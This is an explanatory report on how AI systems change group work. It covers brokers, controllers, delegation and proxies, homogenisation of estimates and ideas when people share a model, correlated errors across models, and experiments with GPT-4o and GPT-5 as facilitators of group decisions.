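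The catalogue has no separate entry for facilitators or mediators. The closest match is the edge controller, which can influence a group by directing its attention.

### AI between groups

Suppose the six people work in two teams of three that never talk to each other. They have six human ties, all within the teams, and lack the nine that would connect one team to the other. An AI broker linked to all six people adds six ties, and everything that passes between the teams goes through it. Each team sees the broker's message but not the conversation it is based on.

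Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that a broker spreads information faster but distorts it, because the broker must compress and translate it. A broker may also make the teams more alike. Claude Tag can act as a broker in a limited way. A member of one channel can ask it to post a summary in another, and Anthropic says a line under the message shows where it came from. Replies to that message do not reach the session that produced it, so if the second team answers, "We tried that last year and it failed", somebody has to tell the first team.

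An edge controller can influence a group without saying anything, for example by choosing who sits together at a conference or which messages each employee sees first. Members don't see the other introductions it could have made. Pairing people who hold different facts can improve the group's memory and reasoning, while people who already agree may have a pleasant conversation but learn very little. Claude Tag's optional "ambient" mode is a mild case, since it selects information users may need from several channels and alerts them to it. Recommendation systems on public platforms do something similar for far larger audiences.

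The evidence is better for controllers than for brokers. Kevin McKee and others trained an AI planner that increased cooperation in human groups by changing who was connected to whom. The planner learned by trial and error and was not a chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether an LLM would do the same. Hemmatian and colleagues add that a controller imposes its objective on the whole network, so a badly chosen objective harms everyone in it.

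### One person directing many agents

Anthropic reports that its employees now spend much more of their time handing tasks to many Claude agents in parallel. Unless the agents work in a shared channel, their results go to one person, and colleagues see only what that person passes on.

Output grows with the number of agents, but one person still has to check it. Suppose each agent delivers one result an hour and each result takes ten minutes to check. Checking the work of six agents takes the whole hour. With a seventh, the person must check less carefully or accept some results unchecked. Similarly, one member of a group can now produce more than the others have time to read.

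Agents can also delegate to other agents. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the instructions, and the errors are independent, the instructions remain intact after four handovers only 81% of the time. Hemmatian and colleagues predict that deeper delegation will compound errors in this way and make it harder to say who is responsible.

They distinguish two jobs for the person in charge. A gatekeeper controls what passes into and out of the cluster of agents, which suits a group with too much repetitive or poor material. A supervisor checks the agents' work, which suits a group whose main danger is undetected error. They conjecture that a person in the wrong job will leave the main problem unsolved. Someone whose only task is to sign off the results may also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, a position Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

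### People represented by proxies

Ruth, Tomas and Iman could each brief an AI agent and let the three agents choose the bookkeeper. There would be three ties between people and agents and three among the agents. With six people, there would be six ties between people and agents and 15 among the agents. The 15 ties among the people themselves might then go unused, and nobody would see the agents' conversations that determined the outcome unless they read the logs.

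Hemmatian and colleagues predict that success in such a group depends more on how well the proxies communicate and how faithfully each represents its person than on how well the people know one another. Proxies could spare people dull tasks such as finding a meeting time, and could speak up for someone who rarely does. But if Ruth forgot to tell her proxy about her phone call, the proxy cannot mention it. In a meeting, a remark by Tomas might have reminded her.

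Hemmatian and colleagues cite research suggesting that people behave less honestly when they delegate to an AI proxy, because the AI, rather than the person, appears to be the one acting.

### Routine cases and hard cases

According to Anthropic, Claude Tag can watch a channel where people submit requests, answer what it can, flag duplicates and send the rest to the right person. Staff can then focus on the requests that need their attention.

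Suppose an AI receives 1,000 requests, answers the 900 it is most confident about and passes the other 100 to employees. If it gets 2% of the 900 wrong, 18 people receive wrong answers that no employee reviews. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that the main weakness of this arrangement is that employees see only the cases the AI is less confident about, so where its confidence is misplaced, the cases that most need a person may never reach one. Checking a random 50 of the 900 would turn up one mistake on average.

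The staff's work changes as well, since they now deal only with the hardest and most consequential cases. They may stop noticing patterns in the easy ones. If forty people ask how to fill in the same box, the form probably needs rewriting, but someone has to see all forty questions to notice the problem.

### The link between people and AI as a bottleneck

All these structures include at least one link between a person and a machine, and Hemmatian and colleagues argue that this link often limits a hybrid group. People read and type slowly, and their instructions to the model lose some information when put into ordinary language. Models also make things up, which adds errors to their replies.

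They draw on a mathematical result about communication networks by Ayaso, Shah and Dahleh. Divide the network into two parts in any way you like. Add up how much the links between the parts can carry, and divide by the number of nodes in the smaller part. The lowest value that any division gives is, roughly, the network's conductance:

conductance = minimum over all divisions of (capacity of the links between the parts ÷ number of nodes in the smaller part)

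The time that the network needs to compute a shared answer is inversely proportional to its conductance, however capable the nodes are.

Suppose three people each have one AI agent. Each link between two people carries 10 messages an hour, each link between two agents carries 1,000, and each link between a person and their agent carries 5. Separating one person from everyone else cuts two links to people and one to an agent, which gives a value of 25. Separating all the people from all the agents cuts three links that carry 15 messages an hour in total, and dividing by the three members on each side gives 5. No other division gives a lower value, so the conductance is 5. Doubling the capacity of the links between agents would not change it, but doubling the capacity of the links between people and their agents would raise it to 10 and halve the minimum time.

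The mathematical result is proven, but Hemmatian and colleagues apply it to hybrid groups only as a conjecture that the weakest set of links limits the group's performance. Links between people and machines also have no fixed capacity, since a single "yes" can settle some questions and a hundred pages may not settle others.

Making the link between a person and an AI faster could also make it less reliable. People who know each other leave out what the other already knows. Hemmatian and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote to an AI this way tended to fail, whereas explicit instructions and frequent checks worked better. Communication with the AI may therefore need the most repetition, even though it is the narrowest link in the group.

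The conjecture is more convincing about speed than about the quality of decisions. Hemmatian and colleagues themselves suggest deliberate pauses so that people can catch up, because a cluster of fast agents may settle on an answer before people start looking for alternatives. On a hard problem, a slow link might give people time to find a better answer.

Experimenters could test this by limiting only the length of messages between people and AI. If a group did as well with this limit as without it, but did worse when its human members could say less to one another, the bottleneck on that task would be communication between the people.

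## Many people consulting one model

When people work separately and somebody pools their results, as in a nominal group, a shared language model may help each person but also make their mistakes and ideas more alike. For numerical estimates, simple arithmetic shows when sharing a model makes the pooled estimate more or less accurate.

### Better guesses, worse average

Suppose the charity asks five volunteers how many guests will come to a fundraising dinner. They guess 70, 90, 105, 120 and 135, and 100 guests turn up. The average guess, 104, is off by only 4, although three of the volunteers miss by 20 or more.

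An identity connects the error of the average with the errors of the individuals:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, so it measures how much the volunteers disagree. The volunteers' squared errors are 900, 100, 25, 400 and 1,225, which average 530. The variance is 514. Subtracting it from 530 gives 16, the square of the average guess's error of 4. The social scientist Scott Page named this relationship the diversity prediction theorem. It follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any set of estimates, however people arrived at them.

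Now suppose all five volunteers ask the same chatbot, which answers 110, and each moves halfway towards that figure. Their guesses become 90, 100, 107.5, 115 and 122.5. Four of the five are now closer to the truth, but their average has moved from 104 to 107. If the chatbot had answered 100, their average would have moved to 102.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot answers 110 | Chatbot answers 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
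| Average squared individual error | 530 | 177.5 | 132.5 |
| Variance of the estimates | 514 | 128.5 | 128.5 |
| Squared error of the average | 16 | 49 | 4 |

When everyone moves halfway toward the chatbot's answer, the variance of their estimates falls to a quarter of its original value, a drop of 385.5, whatever that answer is. The group's average estimate becomes more accurate only if the average squared error of the individual estimates falls by more than 385.5.

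When every volunteer moves halfway toward the chatbot's answer, the new average lies halfway between the old average and that answer. Whether the average improves therefore depends on how the chatbot's answer compares with the old average, not with the individual guesses. An answer of 110 is closer to the truth than three of the five guesses, but it makes the average worse because it is further from the truth than the old average of 104. With these guesses, any answer between 88 and 104 would have improved the average. Answers below the true value of 100 can help because the volunteers' average was too high.

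The chatbot also has far more influence than any volunteer intended. Each volunteer gives its answer half the weight in a single guess, so it gets half the weight in the average. If the charity had counted the chatbot's answer of 110 as a sixth guess, the average would have been 105.

The effect on the average also depends on who consults the model. If only the volunteer who guessed 135 moves halfway to 110, the average improves to 101.5. If only the volunteer who guessed 70 does so, that guess gets 20 guests closer to the true number, but the average worsens to 108 because the low guess had been offsetting the high ones.

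### Errors that point the same way

We can't tell from one dinner whether consulting the chatbot is a good habit, because its answer might be lucky or unlucky. Suppose that over many questions, each person's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly their typical size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ.

The average squared individual error is then σ². The expected variance among *n* people is σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/*n*), because errors that people share do not make them disagree. Subtracting, as in the identity, gives the variance of the average's error:

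σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding people shrinks (1 − ρ)/*n* but doesn't change ρ, the correlation between their errors. If 25 people make uncorrelated errors with a standard deviation of 10, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 2. If a shared model makes each person more accurate, reducing σ to 8, but raises ρ to 0.3, the standard deviation for the average rises to about 4.6, slightly worse than five people would manage without the model. Adding more people would hardly help, because the figure can't fall below about 4.4.

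In this example, a correlation of 0.023 between people's errors cancels the benefit of everybody's greater accuracy. But the example starts from an unusually favourable position. People who read the same news already share errors, and a crowd that starts with a high ρ loses less from sharing a model. If everybody has the same constant bias, averaging can't remove it, and a model without that bias could help a great deal.

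At the extreme, everyone in a group could simply report what one model told them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much independent information such answers contain. They asked each of 15 fairly small models many times to estimate quantities that can only be guessed roughly. For the typical model, the correlation between errors (ρ) was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%, because each model's answers to a question scattered around its own wrong answer. If they had scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

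People who consult a model also have their own knowledge, so their errors should be less alike than this. How much less alike depends on how much they defer to the model.

### Two firms and one algorithm

Sharing an accurate source can also backfire when people compete. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that it can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. The more common worry is that the shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change.

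In a model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. The firms' own rankings are independent and equally accurate, and the algorithm's ranking is more accurate than either.

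Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. In a standard model of imperfect ranking, the Mallows model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for private rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The expected value of a firm's hire is:

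| | Other firm ranks privately | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm ranks privately | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and each gets 6.17. Each would have got 6.21 if both had ranked privately.

When two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the loss comes from the second hire. If the algorithm has underrated the best candidate, both firms work from the same mistaken list. If the second firm made its own ranking, it would have another chance to notice that person.

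Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. One, which they call a preference for the first position, is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on that list. A committee hiring two people would then do well to make a new ranking of the remaining candidates before its second hire. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

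If both conditions hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them both worse off. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well by using it or by ranking privately. That firm would do better if both firms ranked privately, because a rival that ranks privately is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, which is enough to make each firm strictly prefer to use it.

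The theorem does not apply to every better algorithm. In the example with three candidates, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only when it ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing it.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if each firm sees the candidates' true values plus normally distributed noise. They fail in another standard model, Plackett–Luce, where sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy.

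The calculated losses vary greatly. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the two hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the value per firm falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. But if a bad employee can cost a firm more than they bring in, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It is not yet known how large the loss can be in other models.

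### Stories and toys

Creative work usually has no true answer to average towards, but a pool of creative work can lose variety. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Of those who could ask GPT-4 for ideas, 88% did.

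Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had access to AI. Stories by writers with access to one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than unaided stories, and stories by writers with access to five scored 8.1% higher. Scores for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained little.

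Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar each story was to the others in its group, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with up to five. The scores of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer gains from using AI, but readers get a narrower choice of stories. The two firms using the same algorithm are in a similar position. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) adds that AI use may spread even if everyone knows it harms the group, because AI ideas appeal to the average writer. Groups would then have to address the problem by changing how they organise their work, since individuals have little reason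 to give up the tool.

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) found a larger loss of diversity when it reanalyzed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. The experiments had asked people to think of gifts, design toys from everyday objects or find new uses for household items. Participants used ChatGPT, searched the web or relied on their own imagination, and each submitted one idea. On average, evaluators rated the ideas of ChatGPT users as the most creative, but the reanalysis found that those ideas were less diverse as a pool.

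Pools of ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons across five experiments, according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from the researchers' own Mack Institute. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with all of the ideas in the group without AI.

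The toy task is the most striking case and isn't typical. One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in diversity, perhaps because its task left little room for variety. The experiments also used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less so than people's.

Some of the sameness came from the users, many of whom typed similar prompts. Meincke explains that a model given the same prompt repeatedly draws its answers from the same distribution. People who describe their own half-formed ideas give the model something different to work from. Terwiesch points out that varying a prompt takes very little effort.

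Whether lost variety matters depends on what the group needs the ideas for. Suppose a company needs one successful toy. Without AI, 20 people produce 20 different ideas, each with a 10% chance of success. With AI, they produce only five different ideas, each with a 15% chance. If the chances are independent, the company has an 88% chance of at least one success without AI and only 56% with it. If the company instead needed 20 decent product descriptions, the higher average quality would help and the repetition might do no harm.

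### Seeing a model's ideas among other people's

An experiment with a different design found the opposite effect on diversity. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues recruited 844 volunteers online and collected 3,414 ideas for unusual uses of a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before writing an idea, each participant ranked several examples by creativity.

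In the comparison condition, participants saw six human ideas as examples. These initially came from an existing collection, and the latest participants' ideas gradually replaced them, so ideas passed along a chain of 20 people. In the other conditions, ChatGPT had written some of the examples. The researchers varied whether participants saw few or many AI ideas and whether those ideas were labeled.

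Participants who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse pool of ideas than those who saw only human ones. The effect was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means diversity was always higher with AI. Seeing a few AI ideas had a much smaller effect (0.11), and only when they were unlabeled. Participants' own ideas were no more creative on average in any condition, as scored by a model trained on human ratings.

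In chains where people saw only other people's ideas, the ideas became more alike with each round, but this did not happen in chains where people saw many AI ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI ideas partly reset the process by giving people something to build on besides the last few participants' suggestions.

They attribute the difference between their results and those of other studies mainly to how participants used the AI. Their participants only saw its ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for an idea and then developed it, and Lee and Chung's participants were told to use ChatGPT. Someone who asks for a plot is likely to keep much of it, but someone who has to rank a list of suggestions and then add another may treat the list as ideas to avoid.

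The comparison groups also differed, which seems at least as important. AI ideas replaced a writer's unaided thinking in the story experiment, but in the chains they replaced other people's ideas, which were already making participants more alike. A model could therefore reduce variety among people who work alone and increase it in a group whose members copy each other. Researchers can't separate this explanation from the difference between using a model and seeing its ideas, because the experiments also used different tasks and models. They would need to assign people to work alone, see human ideas, see AI ideas or request AI ideas, all on the same task.

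Both experiments showed people the AI's ideas before they wrote their own, so timing does not explain why their results differ.

### Whether a model's errors reach forecasters

The arithmetic from the dinner example applies again in forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro reasons that shared errors can spread from models to a crowd only if the models have biases, different models share those biases, and people absorb them.

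Spiro put 568 questions whose outcomes were already known to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. A correlation of 0.77 would make three such models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, although Spiro puts the figure at 1.3. The correlation barely changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training.

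However, the figure overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was the best forecast anyone could have made. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that nobody could have foreseen.

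To test whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth, and the models' forecasts tended to lie in that direction. After allowing for this, the estimated influence of the models was 0.023, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that estimate, a model forecast 10 percentage points away from the crowd's would move the crowd's forecast by about 0.2 points.

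With so few questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The data are compatible with anything from a slight push away from the models to a pull toward them of 0.7 points for every 10. That upper figure is slightly larger than the estimated pull of the truth over the same period, which was 0.6 points.

Timing is a more serious limitation. Spiro took the crowd's "after" forecast from the first record following 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for about two months and the models in the study did not yet exist. The result shows that Metaculus had not visibly changed by early 2023, but it provides very little evidence about forecasters who have used chatbots for years.

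Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their pooled forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had good reason not to defer. People elsewhere may be less accurate than a model and may gain from following it, even if it moves them all in the same direction.

Spiro also compared biases across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, people were most overconfident in largely the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87). Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data, so asking one may confirm a mistake that a colleague would have challenged. The idea is plausible, but five data points are too few to establish it. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, though chance could easily explain the change.

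### Asking several models

If the problem is that everyone consults one model, an obvious remedy is to consult several. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem shows why this is appealing. If advisers are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right as their number grows. For example, when three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time.

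The person asking doesn't see whether the majority is right, only how the advisers split. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often at least two advisers will stand on each side. With *K* independent advisers, each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the probability of such a split is

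1 − *q*^(*K*−1) (*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1) (*Kq* + *p*)

The subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the user sees a split in about 61%.

As a group adds advisers who are right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes as likely as a correct majority. This happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with only six at 60%, but never at 80% or above. A group that treats any disagreement as a sign of failure would therefore often throw away a good answer.

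The size of a majority still indicates how likely it is to be right. A majority of 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when they split 8 to 6. When three such advisers all agree, they are right 93% of the time. If the three always give the same answer because they share the same errors, their agreement adds no information and they are right 70% of the time.

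Different language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public benchmarks. In nearly every pair, when both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, which people would most want to combine.

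When models make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams made of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

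Combining models can still work if the weights are right. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models and trained two programs on 160 past questions to learn how to combine them. On 94 later questions, whose answers could not have been in any model's training data, both programs were more accurate than any individual model. A simple weighted combination did about as well as a neural network. The programs improved accuracy by learning how the models' errors differed, which requires a record of past answers. Colleagues who compare their chatbots' replies over lunch have no such record, so they can only count how many replies agree.

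In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Three advisers made people more accurate than one did, but five brought no further gain. People relied too much on the advisers when they largely agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

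The advisers in this experiment were simple statistical models that each got 70% of cases right, and GPT-4o worded their explanations. Tsuchiya and Baba had selected the models to disagree on individual cases. Language models that share more of their errors would agree more often when wrong, and trusting their consensus would then hurt people.

### Answering before asking

A group can also protect its members' independence by changing when it uses the model. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

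Suppose a person and an AI answer the same question, and a second person chooses between their answers when they disagree. Each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. In another 9.8%, only the first person is right and the second person sides with them. In another 16.8%, only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. The procedure therefore gets 82.6% of cases right, more than the AI or either person would alone.

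Berger and colleagues applied both procedures to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, because people rarely changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person reached the same answer as the AI 71% of the time.

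The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong. People who had the correct answer and then saw mistaken AI advice kept their answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time. People and AI tended to find the same cases difficult, so their errors were correlated even though they judged separately. Separate judgement did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of its advantage comes from extra human work.

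There is no comparably conclusive evidence for creative tasks. Meincke suggests that teams collect their own ideas before bringing in AI, and then try several models. This is sound because an idea already on paper won't be lost when a chatbot suggests something else. But *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that researchers studying homogenisation have rarely varied the stage at which people contribute, or checked whether their contributions survive the AI's later changes. If the model rewrites everybody's ideas, the results may be similar even when the original ideas were different.

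## Experiments on group decisions with an AI facilitator

Votes and averages can only combine opinions that people already hold. When each person has seen a different part of the evidence, all of those opinions may be wrong, and the group has to talk to find the right answer. Several experiments have tested whether an LLM can improve that conversation.

### A choice that nobody gets right alone

Suppose the charity has two applicants left, Dev and Olga. All three colleagues know that Dev has a diploma and lives nearby. Only Ruth knows that Olga's last employer would gladly hire her again. Only Tomas knows that she has run a charity's payroll, and only Iman knows that she made no mistakes on the work test. If every strength counts equally, the scores look like this:

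| Strengths known to | Dev | Olga |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 1 |
| Tomas | 2 | 1 |
| Iman | 2 | 1 |
| All three together | 2 | 3 |

If Ruth, Tomas and Iman vote immediately, Dev wins 3–0. If only Ruth shares what she knows first, Tomas and Iman see Dev and Olga as tied, and Ruth still prefers Dev. If Tomas also shares what he knows, Iman has reason to choose Olga, but Ruth and Tomas see a tie. All three have to share what they know before everyone has reason to choose Olga.

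This is a hidden profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Groups usually do badly at it. People spend their time on facts everyone already has and tend to bring up facts that favour the option they already like. Teams of AI agents have similar trouble. In Park, Jeong and colleagues' *TeamGym* (2026), splitting the decisive facts among several agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model.

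### More facts but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave a hidden profile task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five people in each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose a host city for a sporting event like the Olympics. Between them, they had ten facts about each of three fictional cities. With one point for each advantage and minus one for each drawback, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that each person's set gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron 1 or 2.

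The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitator was an extra participant, not a professional. Both facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons, and neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

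Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. Human facilitation made no clear difference. GPT-4o seems to have encouraged quieter members to contribute. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. GPT-4o addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

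The decisions did not improve. Without help, 31% of groups chose Eldoron, compared with 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with GPT-4o. Chance could easily explain these differences.

Missing facts were only part of the problem. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 63% would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the points for the facts they mentioned. Across the experiment, facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with a group's choice than facts about the other cities. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people kept favouring the city they had liked at the start.

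### A facilitator that waits

Córdova and colleagues found a large improvement with a different facilitator and task. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All three members saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that the others did not. After at least five minutes of text chat, each member voted. They earned a bonus if all three voted for the best candidate.

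All three did so in 15 of the 46 groups without facilitation (32.6%). When GPT-5 wrote to each member privately, 26 of 46 groups succeeded (56.5%), and the result was the same when it wrote to the whole group.

GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative to the candidate the group was settling on. The software checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 scored each intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. A summary scored higher when several topics were running in parallel, a nudge when a member had been silent for a long time, and devil's advocacy when the group agreed quickly without objections. An intervention scored lower if GPT-5 had recently made one of the same kind.

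If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted while it was writing, the software discarded the message and began again with the latest conversation.

GPT-5 received a candidate's ratings only when members mentioned them, but its instructions still gave it useful information. The shared version's instructions listed which attributes each member could see, so it could direct questions about teaching or funding to the right person. Its summaries also listed how many "exceptional" ratings each candidate had so far, and that number determined the right answer. The facilitator of a real hiring committee would rarely know so precisely what each member knew, and the committee would rarely have such a simple rule for choosing.

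Private and shared facilitation seem to have changed the discussion in different ways. Facts that everyone already had were repeated about half as often in groups with private facilitation as in groups without facilitation, after adjusting for the amount of discussion. Groups with shared facilitation revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.9 under private facilitation and 1.7 without any. They also sent 54% more messages about how to reach a decision. However, private and shared facilitation did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in repetition or in the number of private facts revealed.

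Participants preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight survey questions, most clearly on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with private facilitators disliked that theirs "had different responses for every group member".

### Why the results differ

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
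| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it spoke | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| Starting preferences | Everyone's facts favoured the same wrong city | Each member's facts favoured a different candidate |
| Success | Most members reported that the group chose the best city | All three members voted for the best candidate |
| Success without facilitation | 31% | 32.6% |
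| Success with an LLM | 23% | 56.5%, private or shared |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The GPT-4o results are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The GPT-5 results are compatible with a rise of about 4 to 44 points, so the two ranges barely overlap.

Neither experiment varied the model, group size or task difficulty, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. GPT-5 is the newer model, and its messages were better timed. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for a human facilitator's, and five people had to read them while trying to talk. Participants found GPT-4o more distracting than the human facilitators. But the human facilitators did not improve decisions either, even with their short messages, which suggests that the task was a large part of the difficulty.

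Members' starting preferences probably made the hiring task easier to fix. One member's facts already favoured the best candidate, as though Ruth had wanted Olga before the meeting, whereas nobody in the city task had a reason to argue for Eldoron at first. The group also began with an open disagreement, which gave its members a reason to compare what they knew.

How the researchers counted success may matter even more. Alsobay and colleagues asked every member what the group had decided and used the majority's answer. All the members gave the same answer in 254 of the 281 groups, so a facilitator had little room to increase agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so when two members had chosen correctly, a facilitator could raise the success rate by persuading the third.

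Facilitation did make groups more unanimous. Córdova and colleagues report that it multiplied the odds of a unanimous vote by 4.11 when private and by 4.75 when shared. With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios imply the following numbers:

| | No facilitation | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |
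| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

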